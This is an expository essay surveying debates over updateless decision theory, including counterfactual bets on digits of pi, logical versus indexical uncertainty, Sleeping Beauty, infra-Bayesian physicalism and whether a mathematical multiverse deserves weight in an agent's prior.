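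Demski regards a coin as fair if it belongs to a series that comes out close to half heads and has no other pattern he could exploit. By this standard, one half also seems to be the right initial weight for a distant digit of pi, and calculating the digit doesn't show that this weight was wrong. An open-minded agent should then pay on the predictor's first visit. In the discussion of the post, Demski adds that the bet is more compelling for a digit very far into pi than for one near the beginning, which the agent could hardly have been ignorant of.

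This argument does not explain why the agent should stop paying in later weeks. If one half was the right weight in the first week, it was still the right *initial* weight in the hundredth. Demski's other idea, which he credits to Garrabrant and another researcher, Diffractor, gives a possible reason to stop. It sets the weights by bargaining between the parts of the prior. Suppose the predictor will visit five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses how often to pay by maximizing the product of its final wealth in the two cases.

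| Times the agent pays | Wealth if even | Wealth if odd | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. Under the usual equally weighted average, it would pay all five times and have nothing left in the real case. A bargain of this kind might also limit Lizard World's influence, because the lizards' demands would count as too greedy.

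The result depends heavily on the set-up. If the agent started with $1,000, it would pay every time under the same rule. The product also assumes that each side would have nothing if the bargaining failed, but the odd case would keep its $500, and the even case has nothing to offer it in exchange for paying. Demski acknowledges this and suggests that the payments might be part of a larger bargain in which each side gains something. He calls the whole idea hand-wavy.

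### Objections to open-minded UDT

Several readers were unconvinced by the weekly bet. One compared it to a single bet with a recurring payment, since the agent learns nothing relevant from one week to the next. Demski agreed that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition, and said that Lizard World makes the point better.

Another reader questioned whether Lizard World is a special problem for UDT, since a Bayesian who updates might also believe in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would avoid apples for life. The reader argued that a sensible prior would give both the god and the lizards very little weight. Demski replied that an updating agent has more protection, because evidence can lower the god's probability and a designer can correct the agent's expectations with feedback. Neither helps against the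 lizards, because UDT uses only their initial weight. A third reader thought that worlds with opposite rewards would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated how reliably strange worlds would control the agent's decisions, but he doubted that everything would cancel.

A more technical objection is that ordinary UDT can already handle uncertainty about which prior is right. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which. An updateless agent can follow the policy of finishing the computation and then opening the envelope with the $100. It gets the benefit of learning without changing its prior, as UDT1.5 does when it calculates the digit before a straight bet.

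Demski answered with the example of an AI that gives equal weight to two accounts of human values. On the first, filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing, while on the second, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. If each account applies only to the universe in which it is true, the best policy is to find out which is true and act on it. This is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

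But suppose that, under each account, what happens in both universes matters equally. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the rainbow account is true and 0 if it isn't, for an average of 100. Finding out first is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. Demski calls such accounts "nosy neighbors". He thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior, because mathematical facts available in one world can describe what happens in another.

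One critic argued that no compromise avoids the dilemma. If the agent updates before a particular bet, it gives up the benefits of being known as an agent that pays. If it doesn't update, it must act on its prior. The critic added that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, since a predictor could punish an agent even for updating on which prior it endorses. Demski replied that an agent can pay in some bets and refuse in others, and so get some of the benefits of both updating and not updating. The critic accepted this but pointed out that the dilemma remains in each bet.

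The case for keeping T-even's weight is also incomplete, because it assumes that an updateless agent would never want to rewrite itself. Demski notes that nobody has proved this, and one commenter thinks it is probably false. The commenter argues that a programmer deciding what an AI should do is likely to decide as other people would, while the AI, facing the same choice a thousand years later, may decide as other superintelligent machines would. The programmer may not want the AI to act on its similarity to those machines. Demski replied that a proof would have to assume there are no such differences, which the commenter considered a big assumption.

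Another commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thinks an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. Such an agent would keep paying when the bet depended on a photon, but would eventually stop when it depended on a digit the agent had calculated. The commenter believes that a condition in an existing formal theory implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

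### Wyeth's objection

Wyeth begins his criticism in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* with the arguments for Bayesian reasoning, which he largely accepts. One is that an agent with incoherent betting prices is open to a sure loss, and another is that updating by Bayes' rule keeps an agent's new beliefs consistent with its old beliefs and its evidence. These arguments support consistency, but none of them shows that the agent's initial beliefs were any good.

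Wyeth argues that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. He expects agents with reasonable priors to eventually agree if they update. An updateless agent loses this safeguard. If it also keeps its early beliefs about logic, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth says he "just would not build a robot that way" and concludes that UDT, at least in its current form, shows that consistency can't be the highest standard of rationality.

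Defenders of UDT reply that an updateless agent still learns, because its policy can specify what to do after each observation. Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that its program for calculating digits always gives the wrong parity. It can bet $100 at even money on each digit in a series, and it begins by betting against the program. If the program is correct, the agent loses $100 on the first bet. Its policy can be to trust the program from then on, because it could have lost that bet only if the program was right.

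Wyeth's objection therefore applies only to some early mistakes. The lasting harm comes when a false theory predicts a reward for what the agent does *after* refuting it. T-even does this in the counterfactual bet, and so does Lizard World. In those cases, no observation changes the agent's calculation.

Wyeth also rejects a defence based on a mathematical multiverse, because he sees no direct reason to believe in one. But he thinks a carefully built prior might rescue UDT if it made nearly all commitments look bad until the agent was smart enough to judge them. He reports that Garrabrant sees the problem as one of alignment between an agent's past and present selves.

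Wyeth's alternative is an agent that chooses its commitments using everything it knows at the time. It starts with evidential decision theory (EDT) and rewrites itself when that looks worthwhile, an approach known as *Son of EDT*. If the agent anticipates the bet before it has calculated the digit, it can rewrite itself to pay, and the new version will pay even when it knows that the digit is odd. If it first hears of the bet after the calculation, it has no reason to pay. UDT, by contrast, gives the same answer in both cases.

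This does not remove the problem of the starting moment. A new agent that can rewrite itself freely might do so at once, when it knows almost nothing, and make the same kind of mistake permanent. Wyeth expects the danger to be smaller for mathematics, because the agent may have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and it can use the results. He also grants that Son of EDT is not a clean decision theory, since the agent might pass through a series of increasingly obscure versions. But he doubts that a Bayesian designer can find a better one, because the designer also uses present knowledge to choose a policy for a future agent.

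## One framework for logical and indexical uncertainty

So far, the agent in the bet has been unsure only about mathematics. A real agent is also unsure which universe it is in, and where in that universe. UDT1.5 can include this uncertainty because its world program U may be a weighted sum of many universe programs. At the end of *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev asks whether the right decision theory needs two sets of weights, one over possible universes ("Tegmark level 4") and one over inconsistent theories ("Tegmark level 5"), or whether both reflect a single kind of uncertainty.

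### Two sets of weights

The physicist Max Tegmark sorts proposed parallel universes into four levels. Level 1 contains regions of space too far away for us to see. Level 2 contains regions where the constants of physics have different values, and level 3 contains the branches of the many-worlds interpretation. At level 4, every mathematical structure exists as a universe with its own laws. In *Many Worlds in Context*, Tegmark (2009) argues that few of the usual objections to many-worlds are specific to quantum mechanics, and that the most controversial issues also arise elsewhere.

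No mathematical structure satisfies the axioms of T-even, so T-even describes nothing at Tegmark's level 4. Slepnev therefore used "level 5", which is not one of Tegmark's levels, as the name for a collection that includes T-even.

Let wᵢ be the weight of theory Tᵢ and vⱼ the weight of universe program Uⱼ. Let uᵢⱼ(π) be the utility that Uⱼ returns, according to Tᵢ, if the agent follows policy π. The two-level sum is

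EU(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ · uᵢⱼ(π).

If the counterfactual bet depends on a photon, then under both theories paying loses $100 in half the branches and wins $10,000 in the other half, for an average gain of $4,950. If the bet depends on the digit, paying loses $100 in every branch under T-odd and wins $10,000 in every branch under T-even. With equal weights on the theories, the average gain is again $4,950.

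A merger would replace the product wᵢvⱼ with a single weight mᵢⱼ for each pair of a theory and a universe. This changes nothing if mᵢⱼ always equals wᵢvⱼ, but otherwise the weight of a universe can depend on the theory. Suppose each parity and each path of the photon has a weight of 0.5. With separate weights, "even and reflected" has a weight of 0.25, so a ticket that pays $100 in that case is worth $25. Merged weights could give that pair 0.4 and still give each parity and each path a total of 0.5. The ticket would then be worth $40.

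A designer might want such a connection. If universes with shorter programs get more weight, a universe's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, a mathematical fact that the agent may not know.

Merging can also change the order in which the agent averages. The order makes no difference when utilities add up across universes, but it matters when the value of one universe depends on what happens in the others.

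### A doomsday device

In 2014, Garrabrant listed seven possible reasons to treat the photon and the digit differently, though he did not endorse all of them. One concerns a device that destroys the Earth on one result of a coin flip and does nothing on the other. He would rather the device used a photon than a digit, because the photon leaves the Earth intact in half the universes, while the digit might destroy it in all of them. He considers that outcome much more than twice as bad as destroying the Earth in half of them.

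A commenter replied that utility that is nonlinear in the number of surviving universes would explain this preference. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of s, the share of universes in which the Earth survives. With the photon, s is certainly 1/2, so the utility is about 0.71. With the digit, s is either 1 or 0, so the average utility is 0.5. Losing half the universes lowers this agent's utility by 0.29, and losing all of them lowers it by 1, about 3.4 times as much.

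This calculation adds up the surviving universes within each theory, applies the utility function F, and only then averages over theories. If the agent treated pairs of theories and universes as equally real, it would add up everything before applying F. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the Earth survives in universe j according to theory i, and 0 otherwise. The two methods are

separate = Σᵢ wᵢ · F(Σⱼ vⱼ sᵢⱼ)

merged = F(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ sᵢⱼ).

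| Utility F(s) | Photon | Digit, separate | Digit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √s | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 if s = 0, otherwise (1 + s)/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The agent in the last row places special value on the Earth surviving somewhere. Another commenter, who later withdrew the comment, seemed to have this preference. That commenter would not care which coin decided whether someone kicked a puppy, and would also be indifferent about the doomsday device if 1% of universes would survive regardless. With the utility in the last row, that 1% removes the difference, since both devices score 0.7525. With the square-root utility, the photon device still scores 0.71 and the digit device 0.55.

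*indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* raises a related problem for expected utility theory. The axiom says that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. This makes sense when only one outcome will be real, because C can't affect the value of A if C never happens. But when the outcomes are branches that all exist, the value of saving one branch may depend on how many others survive. With the square-root utility, saving the first half of the branches is worth 0.71 and saving the second half only 0.29. The digit has only one real value, so this reason for giving up the axiom doesn't apply to uncertainty about the digit.

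The difference can also affect the counterfactual bet. Suppose an agent has $100 and values the square root of its average wealth across branches. If the bet depends on a photon, the agent should pay if the prize is above $100. If the bet depends on the digit and the agent keeps the two levels separate, it should pay only if the prize is above $300. If it merges them, the threshold falls to $100. With a $10,000 prize, the agent pays in every case.

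### Waking up once or twice

Garrabrant's list also includes the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they ask how likely it is that the coin landed tails. Some people answer 1/2, and others answer 2/3 because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

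Garrabrant presents an argument that the right answer may depend on the kind of coin. If the coin is a photon, all three awakenings exist in some branch, so Beauty can count them and answer 2/3. (His post gives 1/3, the answer for heads in his set-up.) If it is a digit, only one result is consistent, so she cannot compare two awakenings in one world with one in the other, and she should answer 1/2.

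This distinction doesn't matter when Beauty bets. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a ticket for p dollars that pays $1 if the result was tails. If it was tails, she buys two tickets and gains 2(1 − p). If it was heads, she buys one and loses p. With equal initial weights on heads and tails, her average gain is 1 − 1.5p, so she breaks even at a price of 2/3, whether the result came from a photon or a digit. If the experimenters honour only Monday's ticket, only one ticket counts after tails, and she breaks even at 1/2, again for both the photon and the digit.

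One commenter on Garrabrant's list suggested using a different digit for each run of the experiment. In 1,000 runs, about 500 digits would be odd and 500 even. If odd stood for tails, about 1,000 of the 1,500 awakenings would follow an odd digit, as with photons. The digit and photon cases differ only when a single digit is used, because it gives the same result in every branch. That correlation matters to someone who values surviving universes by their square root, but not to someone who only adds up winnings.

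An updateless agent doesn't need the disputed probability. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday until she learns which it is. She chooses one policy for both awakenings and adds up the consequences.

### Weights as values

Garrabrant takes this further and treats indexical weights as *values*. An agent that chooses the output of its algorithm does not consider which copy it is, because the choice applies to every copy. If it prefers a 99% indexical chance of a reward to a 1% chance, it prefers a universe in which 99% of its copies get the reward to one in which 1% do, so the indexical probability is part of its utility function. Logical probabilities remain beliefs, because they express the agent's uncertainty about what the universe as a whole contains.

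He uses the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 90%. Someone who believes this cares nine times as much about futures with heads as about futures with tails. They would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, even if they don't *want* heads.

How an agent divides its uncertainty between values and beliefs can't be inferred from its choices, because expected utility multiplies the two. An agent that gives "even" a weight of 1/2 and values the prize at 10,000 will make the same choice as one that gives it a weight of 1 and values the prize at 5,000, all else being equal. Garrabrant accepts that the distinction usually changes little.

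Whether a weighting is a value or a belief matters when one person acts on behalf of another. Suppose a friend cares twice as much about branches where the photon was reflected. If this is a value, we should respect it and choose the bet that pays in those branches. But if the friend thinks the digit is probably even and we have calculated that it is odd, we should choose the bet that pays on odd.

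Garrabrant argues that probabilities can be wrong even if they are treated as values. He separates *terminal* beliefs, which an agent holds for their own sake, from *instrumental* beliefs, which the agent infers from them. An instrumental belief is wrong if it does not follow from the agent's terminal beliefs. For example, someone who values simple worlds may infer that an unfamiliar coin is fair when simplicity does not support that inference. By this standard, confidence that the digit is even is a mistaken instrumental belief, because the axioms imply that it is odd.

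This gives T-even a different status from a branch of the world. If the weight on T-even is a belief, an agent that has done the calculation needs a separate reason to keep using it, because a calculation can correct a belief but not a value. The agent can keep the weight if it is a "degree of caring", as in Slepnev's description of a logical prior. Yet Garrabrant says he would pay in the counterfactual bet with either kind of coin, so he does not think the classification settles the decision.

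He is also open to changing the classification. He treats logical uncertainty as belief while he thinks of the multiverse as Tegmark's level 4, but if he came to believe that logically inconsistent universes exist, he would treat their weights as values too. This would be the merged column in the table, and an agent with his aversion to losing every universe would then no longer care whether the doomsday device used a photon or a digit.

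### Boxes and calculators

An earlier post, *Is Reality Ugly?*, divides uncertainty into empirical, logical and indexical. A participant in the 2012 discussion of Slepnev's post on logical probabilities used a similar division for an agent that considers many possible worlds. This division replaces empirical uncertainty with *state uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the joint state of all those worlds.

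If the collection of worlds is large enough, a box will be full in some of them and empty in others, and someone who opens it learns which of these worlds they are in. But every working calculator in every world shows the same parity for the digit, so someone who reads the result learns about the whole collection. The participant therefore considered logical uncertainty closer to state uncertainty than to indexical uncertainty.

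On this view, Slepnev's question pairs the wrong two kinds of uncertainty. But the alternative pairing is less useful at level 4, because if every mathematical structure exists, the agent has no physical fact about the whole collection left to discover. It can still have logical uncertainty about which structures there are and what happens in them, and indexical uncertainty about which one it inhabits. It has state uncertainty only if it doubts that everything at level 4 exists.

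Another participant doubted that the categories matter for probability, using the example of a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the contents then feels the same as not knowing the solution. This is a good reason to give both the same betting odds before anyone solves the problem. But it doesn't show that the agent should treat them alike afterward, because only the contents could have been different.

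*What's the deal with logical uncertainty?* argues that even a coin that has already landed raises the problem of the naive bettor. If the coin landed heads, "tails" is false, and an agent that gives it probability one half is giving weight to a falsehood, as the naive bettor does. The parallel is only partly correct, because "tails" implies the $1 billion only together with the premise that the coin landed heads, which the agent does not have. With the digit, the bettor already accepts every premise needed for the contradiction but has not finished the proof.

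The standard way to add location to a possible world is to use a *centred* world, which pairs a world with an observer's place in it. *If probability is in the map, then what is the territory?* points out that this doesn't help with logical uncertainty and exposes difficulties with indexical uncertainty as well. It suggests that the framework of possible worlds may need replacing. An agent could add the theory as a third entry, but that wouldn't show whether the same rules of averaging and updating apply to each entry.

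### When the agent controls the odds

In a LessWrong discussion of logical uncertainty, one commenter suggested that it might be a mistake to represent either logical or indexical uncertainty as a probability, because the agent partly controls what it is uncertain about.

The commenter's indexical case is the problem of the absent-minded driver. In the usual version, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether this is the first or the second. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected value is

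4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The probability that the driver is at the first exit depends on the choice of p, so the driver can't use it as a fixed input to the decision. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so the first accounts for 1/(1 + p) of the exits reached on average. That is 60% if p is 2/3, 100% if the driver always leaves, and 50% if the driver always continues.

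The same can happen with logical facts. Whether the agent's program returns "pay" is a mathematical question, and the agent determines the answer by deciding. If it assigns a low probability to "I pay" and relies on that probability when it decides, it may not pay as a result, which would make the low probability correct. Spurious proofs can create a similar loop.

The other participant answered that the driver should assign probabilities to the outcomes of each whole strategy. The driver may also have a probability of being at the first exit, but it plays no part in the choice. The critic doubted that this fits Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. The theorem treats an action as a rule that gives an outcome for every state. The critic asked what outcome the strategy of leaving at the first opportunity gives in the state "I am at the second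 exit", which the driver will never reach. The other participant replied that the whole road counts as a single state, but they left open what justifies excluding the separate exits.

A related view avoids indexical uncertainty. If "you" are the abstract algorithm, and not any particular copy, there is only one of you. You have only logical uncertainty about how the algorithm's output affects the worlds that contain it. The weights on those worlds represent your values. Such an agent has one kind of uncertainty, as Slepnev wanted, but still needs two sets of weights.

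The objection about control is weaker for T-even than for the driver, because no policy changes the digit. The agent can therefore fix a weight for each parity before it chooses. It can't fix the predictor's forecast in advance, because the forecast depends on the policy, so UDT1.5 computes the forecast separately for each program it might run.

### One belief about programs and physics

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes a formal theory in which an agent has a joint belief about computations and physical states. The agent's indexical beliefs follow from its beliefs about which computations the universe performs.

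The theory uses *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Infra-Bayesianism is designed for agents that can't assume their hypotheses include the true environment. Roughly, the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it chooses the policy with the best expected result under the distribution least favourable to that policy.

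This rule would change how the agent evaluates the counterfactual bet. Suppose the agent's set includes every weight for "even" from 0 to 1. The worst case for paying is a weight of 0, which loses $100, so the agent refuses. If the set includes only weights from 10% to 90%, the worst case for paying is an expected gain of $910, so the agent pays. The lowest weight in the set must be about 1% for the agent to pay, the same threshold as for an ordinary agent with a single weight.

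*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a more accessible account of the mathematics. Let Γ be a finite set of *computational universes*. Each lists a result for every calculation the agent cares about, so one may list "even" for the digit and another "odd", and most contain errors. Let Φ be a finite set of complete physical histories. A hypothesis is a set of weightings of the pairs in Γ × Φ, so it can connect a program's output to what happens in the physical world.

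These pairs resemble the pairs of theories and universes in a merged sum, but a computational universe is a list of results, not a theory. An agent that considers the list with "even" therefore does not have to apply the principle of explosion. Unlike T-even, which contains all of arithmetic, a bare list does not connect the digit to other calculations, so the agent's hypothesis has to supply those connections.

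Kosoy and Appel then use the *bridge transform* to work out which programs the physical universe runs. Its output includes a subset α of Γ, containing the computational universes compatible with the physical facts. If a calculation has the same result in all of them, the physical universe has performed it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example. If the product is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, nothing in the physical universe can depend on the true answer, so nobody has multiplied the numbers on a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

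A calculation can also be partly visible in the physical world. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the digit is odd and 0.3 if it is even. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one. This total overlap of 0.4 is the part of the physical outcome that doesn't depend on the digit. Kosoy and Appel show that the probability that the universe has *not* run the program is at most 0.4.

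Under the theory, the agent must leave the results of programs partly open. If it had a single probability distribution over them, the bridge transform would imply that almost every program was always running. So an agent that gave each parity a fixed weight of one half could not usefully ask whether anything in its universe depended on the digit.

The agent finds its location in the same way, by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. An agent that treats its observations as fundamental would need extra rules to connect the laws of physics to its camera and motors, but this agent doesn't. A hypothesis has more influence on the agent's policy if it makes the agent's existence likely. A hypothesis with a huge number of copies usually has less influence, because everything happens in it whatever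 the agent does.

The theory appears to treat Sleeping Beauty's two awakenings as one, because it depends only on whether the universe runs a computation somewhere. She has the same memories and sees the same things each time, so both awakenings are the same program running on the same input. An agent could still care about other computations, such as those that record its winnings.

### The price of the merger

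The original bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal further computations. Kosoy and Appel therefore require a loss function that never increases when more computations run. They call this the *monotonicity principle* and find its consequences odd. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse, even if that copy is miserable.

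In the framework's examples, the best-off copy determines the loss. This gives an extreme answer to a version of the doomsday problem. If the universe contains many copies of the Earth, an agent that measures loss this way may count no loss at all when a device destroys half of them, but it could lose everything if a digit decides the fate of every copy.

Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the mathematics contains a mistake, and that we should accept the conclusion. A year later, in a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an author, apparently Kosoy, called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The author wrote that every solution they knew of required accepting something strange, but that the theory was still their best guess.

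*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the cases where as few computations run as the physical facts allow. An agent can then prefer that a computation not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but warned that the transform would no longer behave well when the agent moved to a more detailed picture of the world, which they expected to interfere with learning.

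The theory also differs from UDT in a way that matters for the digit. Under UDT, an agent is responsible for what its program does on any input, including inputs with false memories. Kosoy and Appel object that an agent can't learn unless it can trust its memory and its computer. In their version, the agent's policy controls its response to a history only if the universe produced that history and the computer's reports in it are correct.

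Suppose the agent remembers a computer's report that the digit is odd. In a computational universe where the digit is even, that report is false, so the policy doesn't control what the agent does after such a report, and the agent gets no credit there for being willing to pay. By this rule, an agent that has calculated the digit should apparently refuse to pay. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative, and their naive alternative would hold the agent responsible in both cases. Even with a joint belief, the designer must still decide how far the agent should reason as if a calculation had come out differently.

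The theory does not supply the weights either. Kosoy and Appel leave the choice of a natural simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses to future work.

### Does the multiverse deserve any weight?

Both sets of weights depend on the assumption that an agent has reason to consider universes other than its own. Wei Dai and Cole Wyeth debated this in 2025, after Wyeth criticised updatelessness. Wyeth suspected that people who believe in a mathematical multiverse confuse a reasoning tool with a feature of reality. In his view, agents imagine many computable worlds because doing so helps them succeed in the real one. He also argued that, within our universe, agents that care only about it should outcompete agents that spend resources on other universes.

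Dai considered level 4 a powerful motivation for UDT or something like it, even for someone unsure that level 4 is real. His main argument for level 4 comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A collection can be simpler than its members. For example, a very short program can print every 100-digit number, but a typical such number takes about 330 bits to specify. Similarly, a short program can run all possible programs by giving each a few steps in turn. Dai concluded that supposing all of level 4 exists is simpler than supposing only one universe does.

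Wyeth replied that we would still have to specify which universe is ours. In the example, picking one number from the complete list takes the same 330 bits, so the short program saves no bits for someone who wants to predict that number. Another commenter made the same point about a large universe that contains many copies of one's experiences, where most of the complexity would go into locating them.

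This reply is strong if the aim is to predict what we will see. Dai's concern was whether a decision-maker could dismiss the larger collection, and he doubted that even a superintelligence could rule it out. He also asked why a single universe would happen to have constants that allow intelligent life. Wyeth questioned how confidently physicists can say that life is impossible under very different laws, and suggested that a better theory might determine the constants. He added that even if other universes exist, there may be far fewer of them than at level 4.

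Wyeth put the probability that we live in something like such a multiverse at about 33%. He also thought it likely (though less than 67%) that a superintelligence would recognise that taking the idea seriously is a philosophical mistake. Dai asked what argument could show this, since no observation seemed able to make the multiverse much less probable. Wyeth answered that the simplicity argument is circular, because running every program is bound to look simple if we measure simplicity by program length. Dai replied that the result should hold for any measure that doesn't penalise size, and that our own universe already seems wasteful.

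They also disagreed about whether our universe is computable. Dai saw nothing in it that looks uncomputable. Wyeth pointed out that random-looking events with an uncomputable distribution might appear to us as ordinary coin tosses. By the end of the exchange, Wyeth said his intuitions had moved slightly toward Dai's.

Even a modest weight on the level 4 multiverse could affect the counterfactual bet. Some universes there would contain a predictor that uses another digit, and in about half of those the digit would be even. An agent that has to follow one policy for all digits and values money equally everywhere would gain $4,950 on average by paying if the multiverse exists, and lose $100 if it doesn't. A weight of about 2% is enough to justify paying, and at Wyeth's 33% the expected gain is about $1,570. But this reason to pay comes from ordinary indexical uncertainty about which digit the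 predictor uses. It doesn't apply to an agent that can choose a separate policy for each digit and is asked about the 10^100th digit.

Level 4 gives no weight to T-even itself. Dai's argument does not favor level 5 over level 4, because a short description of T-even's axioms does not produce a universe in which they are true. It might seem to, since a short program can list every theory with finitely many axioms, while no program can list exactly the consistent ones.
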